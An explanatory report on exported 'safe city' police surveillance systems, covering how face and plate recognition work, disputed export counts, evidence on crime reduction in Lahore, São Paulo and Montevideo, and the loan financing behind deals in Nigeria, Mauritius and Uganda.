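# Exported safe city surveillance systems and what they teach about controlling AI proliferation

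## What safe city systems are and how they spread

A safe city system is a police surveillance package made up of public cameras, recognition software, a data network and a command centre where officers bring together camera feeds, alerts, emergency calls and databases. Governments often buy the package from a foreign vendor with a loan from the vendor's home state. Chinese companies dominate the trade, although American, Israeli, South Korean and European firms also sell surveillance equipment to the same buyers. Some vendors prefer the name "smart city", a wider term that also covers traffic management, energy and public services. The trade interests people who study how to limit the harmful spread of artificial intelligence (AI) because it is an early case in which AI products that could clearly be abused crossed borders in large numbers while governments, companies and courts tried various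 ways to restrain them.

### An ordinary deployment

Kenya bought a fairly typical system. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that is the largest supplier of safe city systems, equipped Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014. Huawei says the Nairobi network has 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance units. A wireless network carries their footage to a command centre at the national police headquarters, which supports more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations. African governments typically buy between 2,000 and 5,000 smart cameras at a time, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command.

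Such a system differs from ordinary closed-circuit television in the software behind its cameras. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes packages in which the cameras can recognise faces and number plates, and police can follow people through public space in real time from the command centre. The software compares the footage with a watchlist, a stored set of faces or plates that the police are searching for. Operators can also link the footage to identity registers, driving licence records and telephone records to find the name and address of someone in a crowd.

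Several companies usually build a safe city system together. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020), describes projects in which one firm provides the core platform while others add cameras, extensions or components, and some cities mix Chinese and Western technology. Greitens found no systematic data on which company supplies which part. This gap matters for controlling the systems because a rule aimed at one vendor may leave most of a city's system untouched.

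### Dual use, proliferation and the means of restraint

Safe city systems are dual-use technology, meaning they have both ordinary civilian uses and harmful ones. Police can use the same camera network to find a stolen car or to follow a journalist home, with no extra equipment. Greitens notes that better surveillance may improve public safety in general and at the same time help a government repress its opponents.

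Proliferation, a term familiar from arms policy, is the spread of a capability to actors who may use it harmfully. Arms policy and public security technology already overlap in at least one company, the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned firm that concentrates on defence electronics. The United States sanctioned CEIEC in 2013 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran, North Korea and Syria. CEIEC has also had a large part in public security projects in several Latin American countries.

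Governments try to limit proliferation mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions. Companies can also restrain themselves through human rights due diligence, which involves checking before and after a sale whether a product may contribute to abuse. Export controls are legally binding, but due diligence is largely voluntary unless a law, lender or investor requires it.

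### How the trade grew

Chinese firms were selling these systems before the Chinese government had a programme to promote them. Greitens and other researchers traced foreign adoptions of Chinese policing platforms back to 2008, and Huawei was marketing its version abroad from about 2010. China announced the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of lending and construction in other countries, in 2013. Bulelani Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* dates the promotion of the initiative's technological offshoot, the Digital Silk Road, to 2015. Most of the adoptions Greitens recorded came in the few years before 2020, so adoption grew fastest while the state was promoting the systems.

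The timing does not prove that Beijing drove the sales. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely than others to adopt the platforms, but so were countries with high crime rates. Huawei adapted its pitch to the customer, stressing crime to Latin American buyers, extremist threats to Middle Eastern ones, and data handling and environmental protection in its European material. Mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety departments often made the first decision. They had crime figures and elections to think about and sometimes knew little about cybersecurity.

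Other suppliers joined Huawei in the market. Gagliardone (2020) describes Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, using the reputation of Chinese technology to sell safe city systems in large African cities. Hikvision and Dahua supplied cameras, and specialists such as SenseTime and CloudWalk supplied face recognition. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Steven Feldstein cited CloudWalk's facial recognition project in Zimbabwe alongside Huawei's safe city projects in Kenya, Zambia and Uganda. Non-Chinese firms were also active. In the Philippines, IBM had smart city projects in Makati, Cebu and Davao, and Huawei had a safe city project in one district of Manila.

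### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how widely safe city systems have been exported differ by a factor of five or more. The best-known estimates date from 2018 to 2020, but the reasons they disagree still apply to any new one.

Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, made one of the most transparent counts in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019). They searched English and Chinese sources published up to September 2019, including Huawei's promotional material, government websites, news reports and two earlier databases, and found 73 agreements in 52 countries. They counted contracts, memoranda of understanding and other forms of collaboration that mentioned a safe city or included at least one security product from Huawei's list, such as a command centre, video cameras or plate recognition.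 An agreement could cover a whole country, a single neighbourhood or a private commercial development. They excluded Huawei's work in areas such as public Wi-Fi, energy and schools unless it included a security product.

The CSIS figure therefore counts only Huawei deals that can be found in public sources, and it does not measure how many cameras were running. In November 2018, for example, the Philippine interior department agreed with Huawei and a Chinese construction company to build a 12,000-camera system. A deal like this meets the CSIS definition as soon as it is signed, but when Greitens wrote in April 2020, construction was only due to begin that year.

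Huawei's own figure was far larger. In its 2018 annual report, the company claimed that its safe city solutions served over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions, three times the number in its 2015 report. Greitens asked Huawei for a list of the countries, but the company declined to provide one. Without a list, nobody outside the company can tell whether a "served" city had a full command centre or had bought a single product.

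Other Huawei figures from the same period add to the doubt. According to Converge Digest's *Huawei posts 2018 revenue*, the company said it had helped more than 160 cities in over 40 countries and regions carry out smart city projects. Safe city platforms are supposed to be one component of smart city projects, yet Huawei's safe city count was more than four times its smart city count. A year later, Huawei's *2019 Annual Report* used the same figure, "more than 700 cities", for those that had chosen Huawei as a partner for digital transformation in general. The company may have been using separate definitions for separate product lines, but the 700 figure is best read as a marketing claim because it is unclear what Huawei counted.

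Greitens's team set a stricter technical test than CSIS. It counted a city only if it had a platform that integrated and analysed data to support at least one command centre; buying Hikvision cameras was not enough. The team still found adoptions in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, probably because it included every Chinese vendor and also searched French and Spanish sources. Greitens compared these results with earlier reports by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and judged that the true number lay between the outside estimates and Huawei's claim.

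| Who counted | Published | Result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 2018 | 18 countries | Countries with Chinese surveillance technology that its report discussed |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute | April 2019 | 43 countries | Countries with Chinese surveillance technology in its survey of Chinese technology firms |
| Huawei | 2019, for 2018 | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions | Cities "served", without a definition or a list |
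| CSIS | November 2019 | 73 agreements in 52 countries | Publicly visible Huawei deals, including memoranda |
| Greitens | April 2020 | At least 80 countries | Policing platforms with a command centre, from any Chinese vendor |

Counts for Africa alone vary in the same way. Jili puts the number of African governments using Huawei surveillance technology at sixteen. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries with Chinese-backed smart city surveillance, but not Nigeria, which is the continent's largest buyer according to more recent research.

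### The trade in 2026

That research is *Smart city surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, published on 12 March 2026. Its editors are Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who directs CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation. They worked with members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics. Researchers wrote separate reports on their own countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, they concentrated on systems that watch public places through face or number-plate recognition. The Open Society Foundation paid for the work.

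The researchers found that the 11 countries had spent at least $2 billion to date. The institute explained in a note to its press release, carried by the news agency Inter Press Service in *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), that the total is a minimum because governments often keep surveillance spending secret. The researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half of the known total.

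Jevans Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* reported that Chinese companies had supplied equipment to all 11 countries. Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* also lists suppliers from the United States, Israel, Russia, Iran, Japan, South Korea, France, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. It puts total spending more exactly at $2.1 billion and counts 35,542 smart cameras in 2025, about 10,000 of them in Nigeria. The count excludes Zimbabwe, for which the researchers had no figure.

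Spending works out to roughly $59,000 per camera. This is a crude estimate, because the spending and camera totals do not cover exactly the same countries, but it is far more than a street camera costs. The other products and services in the package help explain the difference. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview from April 2026, Wakabi says these include software platforms, data analytics, training and continuing technical support from Chinese vendors. Buyers then depend on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades long after delivery.

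The 11 countries are only a sample of African users. Ghana, for example, was not in the study but has been installing cameras with Huawei's facial recognition in Accra, in regional capitals and at ports of entry. Roberts has suggested that the market across the continent could reach $10 billion. Scaling the $2 billion total from 11 countries to all 55 gives the same figure, but this may overstate the market because the sample includes several of the continent's largest economies. Comparing the 2026 total with the institute's previous survey would not measure growth, because *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, 2023) covered a different set of five countries and included internet interception, phone interception, social media monitoring and biometric identification alongside safe city systems.

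New projects have continued to appear. Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, a day after the institute published its findings. In September, Malawi's communications regulator recommended AI surveillance cameras across the city of Blantyre (Whitehead, 2026, *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*).

### From maker to misuse

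Many parties help put a safe city system in place before police can misuse it. Manufacturers make the chips, cameras and software. A vendor assembles them into a package, and its home government may require an export licence. A bank often lends the money. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) outlines a typical Chinese arrangement, in which the loan is tied to purchases from named Chinese firms. A ministry or mayor signs the contract, engineers install and maintain the equipment, and the police decide whom to put on the watchlist. Parliaments, courts and journalists in the buying country may learn of the system before it starts running, years later, or never.

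People at each of these points had some power to refuse, set conditions or withdraw support, but many did not use it. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, described the market for private surveillance technology as a "free for all", and governments in several countries have used safe city systems against their critics. But some officials, companies, lenders and judges did intervene. The record of the trade can show where they did so, from manufacture to misuse, and whether the buyer then went without the system, accepted limits on it or found another seller.

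## How the systems work and whether they reduce crime

### From a video frame to a police stop

A face recognition alert begins when a street camera films someone and detection software finds the part of the frame that contains a face. This step does not identify the person. It can run on a server in the command centre or inside the camera itself, which engineers call edge processing. Prodam's *Descrição macro de módulos e funcionalidades*, a technical annex from the São Paulo city government's technology company, describes the edge version, in which the camera captures the scene, crops out the object of interest, gives it a first classification, then transmits and logs it. Sending a cropped face uses far less network capacity than sending continuous video.

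Recognition software then converts the crop into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers that a neural network calculates from the image. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, so that two pictures of the same face produce similar lists and pictures of different faces produce dissimilar ones. The software compares the new template with every template stored in the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

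If the best score passes a set threshold, the command centre gets an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the list, for instance because the camera caught them at an angle or in poor light. São Paulo raised its threshold from 90% to 92% after reviewing the first months of Smart Sampa, the city's network of 40,000 public and private cameras. These percentages are scores on the software's similarity scale, not the probability that two faces belong to the same person.

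Detectives can also search without a threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold, from "investigation", which does not. In an investigation, a detective submits a photograph and gets back the most similar faces in the database, even if the database does not include the person in the photograph.

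Smart Sampa's operators must validate every live alert before they send a patrol, according to Prodam's *Ficha de produto Smart Sampa*. They also check the national database of arrest warrants. Officers then stop the person in the street. If identity documents do not settle the matter, they take the person to a police station, where the police confirm the identity and the warrant.

### Number plates and registers

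Number plates are easier to match than faces because a plate is a short string of characters. The software finds the plate in the image, reads the characters and looks for the same string on a watchlist of stolen or wanted vehicles. In Brazil, Governo de Goiás' *Caderno de Especificações Técnicas Mínimas e Obrigatórias* (2024) requires the state's suppliers to have the camera itself read the plate, and sets a standard for sending the data to the state security department. A misread character or a copied plate can cause a false alert, and even a correct reading doesn't identify the driver.

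Watchlist alerts concern people the police already want, but links to other registers make it possible to follow everyone else. The system can record each face or plate a camera reads, along with the place and time. A vehicle register gives the name of the car's owner, and the photographs in an identity register or driving licence file allow a face to be matched to a name. A telephone register links that name to a number, and the phone company's records show which masts the phone used. Suppose a camera reads a woman's number plate on a ring road at 7.40, another recognises her face outside a clinic at 8.15, and her phone connects to a mast near a newspaper office at noon. Once all three records are linked to her name, anyone with access can sort them by time and trace her movements that morning. Heidi Swart, a South African journalist and researcher, told ADF that stored camera data combined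 with a population register can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time".

*Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, by Fernández Barrio, describes a search of this kind. São Paulo's security secretary, Orlando Morando, uploaded a photograph of himself in front of a reporter, and within seconds the screen filled with pictures of him around the city. The city says Smart Sampa keeps no database of its own and stores no personal information except images tied to wanted or missing people. Morando was neither wanted nor missing, so the safeguard depends on who operators choose to look for, and the same search would work on a government's critics.

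### Why most alerts can be wrong

A facial recognition system can classify almost every face correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 1,000,000 faces pass a city's cameras in a day, and 50 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 45 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts are correct. If an operator needs two minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 35 hours.

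The result follows from how rare wanted people are. In general, if *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *h* the share of them that the system finds and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alerts is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *h*. A perfect hit rate would add only five true alerts to the example and raise the share of correct alerts to 5%. Lowering the false-alert rate changes the result much more:

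| False-alert rate | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 0.0003% | 3 | 45 | 94% |

The table uses a 90% hit rate throughout, but with the same software and cameras, a stricter threshold would reduce true matches as well as false alerts. If the hit rate fell to 70% at the lowest false-alert rate, 92% of alerts would still be correct, but the system would miss 15 wanted people instead of five.

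A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because each added face is another chance of a false match. If each comparison has a small probability *m* of a false match, a search against *N* faces has a probability of roughly *N* × *m* of producing a false alert. A city that gets 1,000 false alerts a day from a watchlist of 1,000 people could therefore expect nearly 10,000 a day if it extended the list to 10,000 people without raising the threshold.

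Face recognition software has become accurate in laboratory tests. In NIST's 2024 results, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false-alert rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The French biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its newest algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors on NIST's visa and border images than its 2025 entry, and came first in a test with a database of 12 million people. Most street cameras take worse pictures than mugshots and border photographs, so a buyer cannot assume the same accuracy in a crowd.

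London's police have the lowest false alert rate of the street deployments in the table. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025 (0.0003%). The deployments led to 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the 10 were black. The police told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The South East Londoner reported that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all London alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Field figures like these leave out misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

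A low false alert rate does not make a system useful when nobody on the watchlist walks past. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations and got only one alert, which was false. That is the same 0.0003% false alert rate that the Metropolitan Police recorded.

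Human checks do not catch every mistake. London officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Errors also get past operators in São Paulo, where the city government's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* counts 1,334 people whom officers stopped after face recognition alerts between May and November 2025. Police arrested 1,198 of them, released seven on the spot and took 129 to a police station before letting them go. The software had matched 36 of the 129 to the wrong person. Another 88 were correctly identified, but the courts' database still listed their warrants as active when they were no longer valid. Half of those warrants were for unpaid child support. Better face recognition would not have helped these 88 people, because the fault lay in the watchlist.

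The city stresses that nobody went to prison because of a false match, but even a few hours in custody can be serious. Fernández Barrio reported that in December 2025 police held an 80-year-old retiree for hours after the system wrongly matched him to a rapist.

### What has to keep working

A safe city system needs electricity for its cameras, network and servers, and enough storage for the video. A high-definition camera producing four megabits of video per second fills about 43 gigabytes a day. A network of 2,000 such cameras, at the low end of a typical African purchase, would need around 2.6 petabytes to keep a month of footage. The buyer also has to pay for software. Governo de Goiás' *Caderno de Especificações Técnicas Mínimas* (2025) lists the licences for face recognition and for viewing other systems' cameras as separate items. Technicians have to clean, repair and replace cameras,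 and trained operators have to watch the screens and answer alerts.

Some of this failed in Lahore, Pakistan. The city opened a $150 million system in January 2018 with Huawei as its main partner. The system had 8,000 cameras, and *The Lahore Safe City Project*, a page by Arup, the engineering firm that designed it, puts the monitoring staff at 400. Even if all 400 worked at once, each would have 20 cameras to watch. By September 2022 about 2,000 cameras were defective. In *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022), the chief operating officer of the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the system, said a company had signed a five-year maintenance contract and then reneged on it.

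*Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi* (Feroze, 2024) found that the problem had got worse, with only 5,259 of the 8,000 cameras working on 1 June 2024. Feroze, a Pakistani civil servant, interviewed police officers and officials at the authority and obtained ten years of crime data. Power cuts, building works and bad weather disabled some cameras each day, but disputes with Huawei over maintenance and replacement accounted for about 3,000 of the losses. The authority was spending 782 million rupees a year on maintenance, about a fifth of its budget, and had too few experts of its own to take over the work. It has since made a new arrangement to replace the cameras, and the systems it is building in 18 other districts use software from a provincial government agency. Buyers can therefore become less dependent on a vendor over time, which limits how much pressure foreign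 governments can apply by withdrawing service.

Working cameras were also of little use to many detectives. To get footage, an investigator had to go to the command centre in person, hand in their phone, wait for a search and collect the result on a CD. When Feroze surveyed 100 investigators about why they did not use the service, 42% cited their workload, 28% the cumbersome procedure and 13% broken cameras. The average investigator had 171 cases in 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of Lahore's recorded street crimes in which the authority supplied evidence fell from about 13% to about 7%, although the number of cases it helped with rose from 455 to 2,596. The original plan included tools for predicting crime, but they did not exist six years after the launch.

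### Claims that crime fell

Vendors and police forces often credit safe city systems with large falls in crime. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the Kenyan regions its system covered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared this claim with reports from Kenya's National Police Service and found a smaller decrease in Nairobi and a slight increase in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the system was installed. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) reports that both cities recorded further increases in 2018.

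Some claims about the systems' results cannot be verified. In one presentation, Huawei credited its system with cutting violent crime by 15% and raising "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3% in a place it called only "XX Safe City". CSIS noted that the company gave no location, time period or source for these figures.

The police statistics contradict Huawei's figure for Kenya, but they do not show that the cameras failed, because crime might have risen even more without them. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of cameras from everything else that changed. Lahore's figures show how such a comparison can make cameras look either more or less effective than they are.

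Lahore's cameras cannot explain all the changes in crime reported there. Police sources told Ilyas (2021), in *Advanced surveillance keeps crime at bay in Lahore*, that the cameras had halved crime. Feroze found that recorded street crime rose almost tenfold, from 3,577 cases in 2018 to 35,573 in 2023. In March 2026, the authority credited its cameras and AI with a fall of about 74%, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc*.

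The choice of starting year explains part of the contradiction. According to Dawn, Lahore's police reported that serious crime in June 2025 was 75% lower than in June 2023 and 53% lower than in June 2024. Street crime in Feroze's series peaked in 2023, and a 75% fall from that peak would still leave it at about two and a half times its 2018 level.

Pakistani police are judged on their crime statistics, so they often avoid registering thefts and robberies that victims report. Feroze warns that the totals therefore measure registered crimes rather than actual crimes, and a change in registration could produce much of the jump after 2020. Cameras may themselves lead more victims to report crimes, because victims expect the police to find the offender. The police also changed other things at the same time, and the 2026 announcement credited both the cameras and a joint strategy with the city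 police and the province's Crime Control Department.

Tariq and colleagues avoided the registration problem by using calls to Lahore's emergency number. They tested whether the trend in calls changed after the cameras arrived, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Street crime fell significantly in the short run, but they found no reduction in the long run. They suggested that the authority might have used the technology badly or put cameras on too few roads. The study had no comparison area, so something else in Lahore at the time could have caused the early fall. Feroze compared Lahore with Karachi, where recorded street crime only doubled between 2018 and 2023. But Karachi already had more than 2,000 cameras, and its police may have registered crime differently.

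### Studies with a comparison group

Researchers can better estimate the effect of cameras by comparing places that received them with similar places that did not. Suppose monthly offences fall from 100 to 72 on streets with new cameras and from 100 to 90 on similar streets without them. If researchers looked only at the streets with cameras, they would estimate that the cameras prevented 28 offences a month. Subtracting the fall of 10 on the other streets reduces the estimate to 18. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if offences on both groups of streets would have followed the same trend without the cameras.

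Uruguay provides one of the better tests outside the rich countries where most early research took place. In 2013 the government began installing cameras in parts of Montevideo, and police officers watched them continuously and sent patrols. *Police-monitored cameras and crime*, by Munyo and Rossi, uses every crime reported in the city, broken down by street segment, and estimates that crime fell by about 20% where the cameras went up. It finds no significant sign that crime moved to other streets. Thefts and robberies fell, but assaults and domestic violence, which happen more often indoors, did not. The programme cost about $350,000 and prevented around 420 offences a year, or roughly $830 per offence. Police presence also increased, so the 20% is the joint effect of cameras and officers, and the study contains no evidence that face recognition contributed. The paper also cites a study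 of Medellín, Colombia, where crime reports fell by 24% in areas the cameras covered but arrests did not change significantly. Both results suggest that visible cameras deter some offenders without helping the police catch many more.

Face recognition did less well in São Paulo. Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes used difference-in-differences to study the city's Smart Sampa system from February 2024 to July 2025. According to Monteiro (2025), in *Segurança pública, vigilância algorítmica e garantias constitucionais*, they found no statistically significant effect on robbery, theft or homicide, and no significant increase in arrests, either of people caught in the act or of people with outstanding warrants. The arrest result is surprising because the system's operators count thousands of captured fugitives. Police might have caught some of those people anyway, or the extra arrests may be too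 few to show up in the total for a city of 12 million. The study does not rule out a small benefit, but it gives little support to a programme that costs about $2 million a month.

São Paulo officials point to a fall of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025 as evidence that the city's Smart Sampa surveillance system works. But murders, robberies and thefts in Brazil had been falling since 2018, before the new technology became widespread, according to an article quoted on the link blog skybrian. Some of the city's decline would probably have happened without Smart Sampa.

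Systematic reviews, which pool many evaluations, find that ordinary public cameras reduce crime modestly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarises several of them. A 2009 review of 44 studies by Brandon Welsh and David Farrington found that crime fell by 16% on average, mostly because of a 51% fall in car parks. Effects in other settings were small and not statistically significant. A larger review in 2019, by Eric Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Amanda Thomas, covered 76 studies and also found significant reductions in residential areas. Of the 50 studies that checked whether crime moved elsewhere, only six found that it did, while 15 found that nearby areas benefited too. *The internationalisation of cctv surveillance*, a later review of 162 evaluations, also found modest reductions, which varied by country.

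Whether cameras reduce crime depends heavily on how police use them. In the 2019 review, cameras reduced crime when staff actively watched them, but not when they only recorded. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, a summary of that review, adds that cameras worked better alongside other measures. It recommends combining them with such measures and aiming them at vehicle and property crime. Lahore's network met few of these conditions. A third of its cameras were out of order, and many detectives were unwilling to ask for footage.

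African buyers have not tried to find out which of these results applies to them. ADF reported Tony Roberts as saying that the Institute of Development Studies' team had seen no effort to measure the systems' effectiveness in any of the 11 countries it studied. The Montevideo study needed only the date and place of each camera's installation and the location of each reported crime, which a police force with a command centre could easily record.

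## How the systems are financed and sold

Few interior ministries can pay for a national camera network out of one year's budget, so a vendor that brings a lender has a large advantage. The financing often determines which company gets the contract, and a later government may still be repaying the loan after the cameras have stopped working.

### From the pitch to the last repayment

Vendors often propose a system before the government asks for one. Police in Mauritius were discussing an upgrade to their existing cameras when Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid for a full safe city system in 2015, according to L'Express' *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022), an essay that the Hoover Institution first published. The public heard of the project a year later, in the budget speech.

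If ministers like the proposal, the government looks for a lender. For a Chinese system, the lender is usually the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank). It offers a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's own country or a named vendor. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million China Eximbank loan tied to cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The bank often pays the vendor directly as the work proceeds, and the government owes the bank.

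The buyer usually signs a commercial contract with the vendor, which fixes the price, and a loan agreement with the bank. In Nigeria, Mauritius and Uganda the commercial contract came first, so the vendor and the price were settled before the government borrowed the money. Uganda signed with Huawei in May 2018, but its parliament did not vote on the loan until 25 April 2019. By then Huawei had installed 1,756 of the first 3,233 cameras and had slowed down because the police were late in paying. The Parliament of Uganda's *Official Report of the proceedings of Parliament (Hansard)* (2019) records an MP, Peter Okot, asking what the government would do if parliament refused. The ministers did not answer him, and parliament approved the loan after less than an hour and a half of debate.

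The Nigerian and Mauritian loans both run for 20 years, with a seven-year grace period in which the borrower pays only interest, so the ministers who sign such loans leave most of the repayment to their successors. Maintenance is a separate cost, and the buyer may not have planned for it. Ugandan MPs asked repeatedly who would maintain the cameras, and the minister replied that the police would recruit people, whom the contractor would train before handing over the system.

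A first contract often leads to a larger one. The Institute of Development Studies reports that Ghana hired Huawei and another Chinese company, Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology, to install 800 cameras in 2012 for $176 million. In 2018 Ghana signed for 8,400 more, with $200 million from China Eximbank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana. The project also expanded an existing data centre. A new vendor would have had to connect its cameras to the equipment already there or replace it.

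### Other ways to pay

Under supplier credit, the vendor lends to the buyer or lets it pay later, often with backing from a state bank. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) describes the largest African example, a $1.5 billion loan that ZTE offered Ethiopia in 2006 with backing from the China Development Bank. The loan paid for a telephone network rather than cameras, but it shows how a vendor can supply both the equipment and the financing.

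A long-term, interest-free loan is close to a grant. China's Ministry of Commerce lent Mauritius 12.4 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for police cameras and radios in 2005, according to AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary that tracks Chinese lending. The later Eximbank loan was much larger.

Governments also use their own budgets, usually for a first phase or a down payment. Uganda's parliament approved 60 billion shillings (about $16 million) to start buying cameras before the government asked to borrow the rest, according to *Surveillance State* (2022) by Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights organisation. Uganda then turned to commercial banks, which charge far more than China Eximbank.

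### Four deals checked against the records

| Buyer and vendor | Price | Main lender | Interest and term | How the vendor was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, ZTE (2010) | $470 million | China Eximbank, $399.5 million | 2.5%, 20 years | Parliament and a court later ordered inquiries into the award |
| Mauritius, Huawei (2017) | $465.3 million in police leases | China Eximbank, $73.7 million | 2%, 20 years | No tender, on national security grounds |
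| Uganda, Huawei (2018) | $120.3 million | Banks led by Standard Chartered, $104 million | 5% or 8%, 12 years | An MP alleged that the government "headhunted" the contractor |
| Philippines, Huawei and a Chinese builder (2018 plan) | 20.3 billion pesos, about $400 million | China Eximbank, 19.1 billion pesos | Not stated | Agreement signed during a state visit |

Nigeria's loan is the best documented. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security* records that the bank covered 85% of ZTE's contract and the government paid the other $70.5 million. The money paid for about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, as well as a police telephone network with capacity for 1.5 million lines, video conferencing, police databases and an emergency number.

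Workers finished the network in 2012, but it lay idle for years because it cost too much to run. Vandals and road accidents destroyed most of the cameras. Fortune (2016) reported that the project had come to "next to nothing". Nigeria's first repayment of principal was due in December 2017, after the system had failed.

Figures from Nigeria's Debt Management Office, published in TheCable's *The 11 projects funded by China’s $3.1bn loan to Nigeria*, confirm the loan. They show that the bank had paid out the full $399.5 million and that Nigeria had repaid $76.83 million of principal. AidData puts the principal repaid by the end of 2020 at $92.19 million. Both amounts are consistent with equal half-yearly instalments of about $15.4 million until September 2030. If Nigeria has kept to that schedule, it still owes about $123 million.

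The Institute of Development Studies puts Nigeria's spending on smart city surveillance at $470 million. The contract is also a reason to treat that figure with caution. If it refers to the ZTE deal, it includes the cost of the police telephone network, and most of the cameras bought under the deal are gone.

In Mauritius, China Eximbank lent to Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, and the government guaranteed the loan. Mauritius Telecom then leased the cameras, command centre and radios to the police for 20 years. L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit* (2021), a summary of the national auditor's findings, gives the payments as $410 million for the cameras and command centre, $9.3 million for steel poles and $46 million for radios.

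The leases cost more than six times the Eximbank loan, but that ratio overstates Mauritius Telecom's markup because the loan covered only part of Huawei's price and the lease payments are spread over two decades. Even with future payments discounted by 8% a year, the leases were worth roughly $230 million at signing, three times the loan. The difference has to cover the rest of Huawei's price, any upkeep and Mauritius Telecom's margin, and outsiders cannot tell how much each accounts for because the contracts are secret. The state bank's cheap credit may therefore have helped Mauritius Telecom more than the police.

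The Institute of Development Studies' figure of $456 million for Mauritius equals the sum of the camera and radio leases, so it appears to be a 20-year commitment rather than money already spent. The institute's $2 billion total probably includes both commitments and past spending.

The auditor also found the project far behind schedule. In January 2021, a year and a half after the planned completion date, the police had tested cameras at only 756 of 2,000 sites, and only one of seven sub-command centres was working. The auditor could not verify payments of 760 million rupees because the police had not produced the documents.

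Uganda's official figures differ slightly. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018) put the project's total cost at $126.2 million, including $22 million from the budget. The committee that examined the loan gave the government's share as $20.5 million, which makes the total $124.5 million. Huawei's contract was for $120.3 million, according to PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019).

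An MP put the loan's interest rate at 8%, but David Bahati, the planning minister, told parliament that it was 5%. PML Daily reports 8% for both the interest and the insurance premium, so people may have confused the two. With annual instalments and a three-year grace period, interest on $104 million comes to about $42 million at 5% and $67 million at 8%. The committee called the loan "highly non-concessional", meaning that it contained little or no subsidy, but recommended it because it considered fighting crime urgent.

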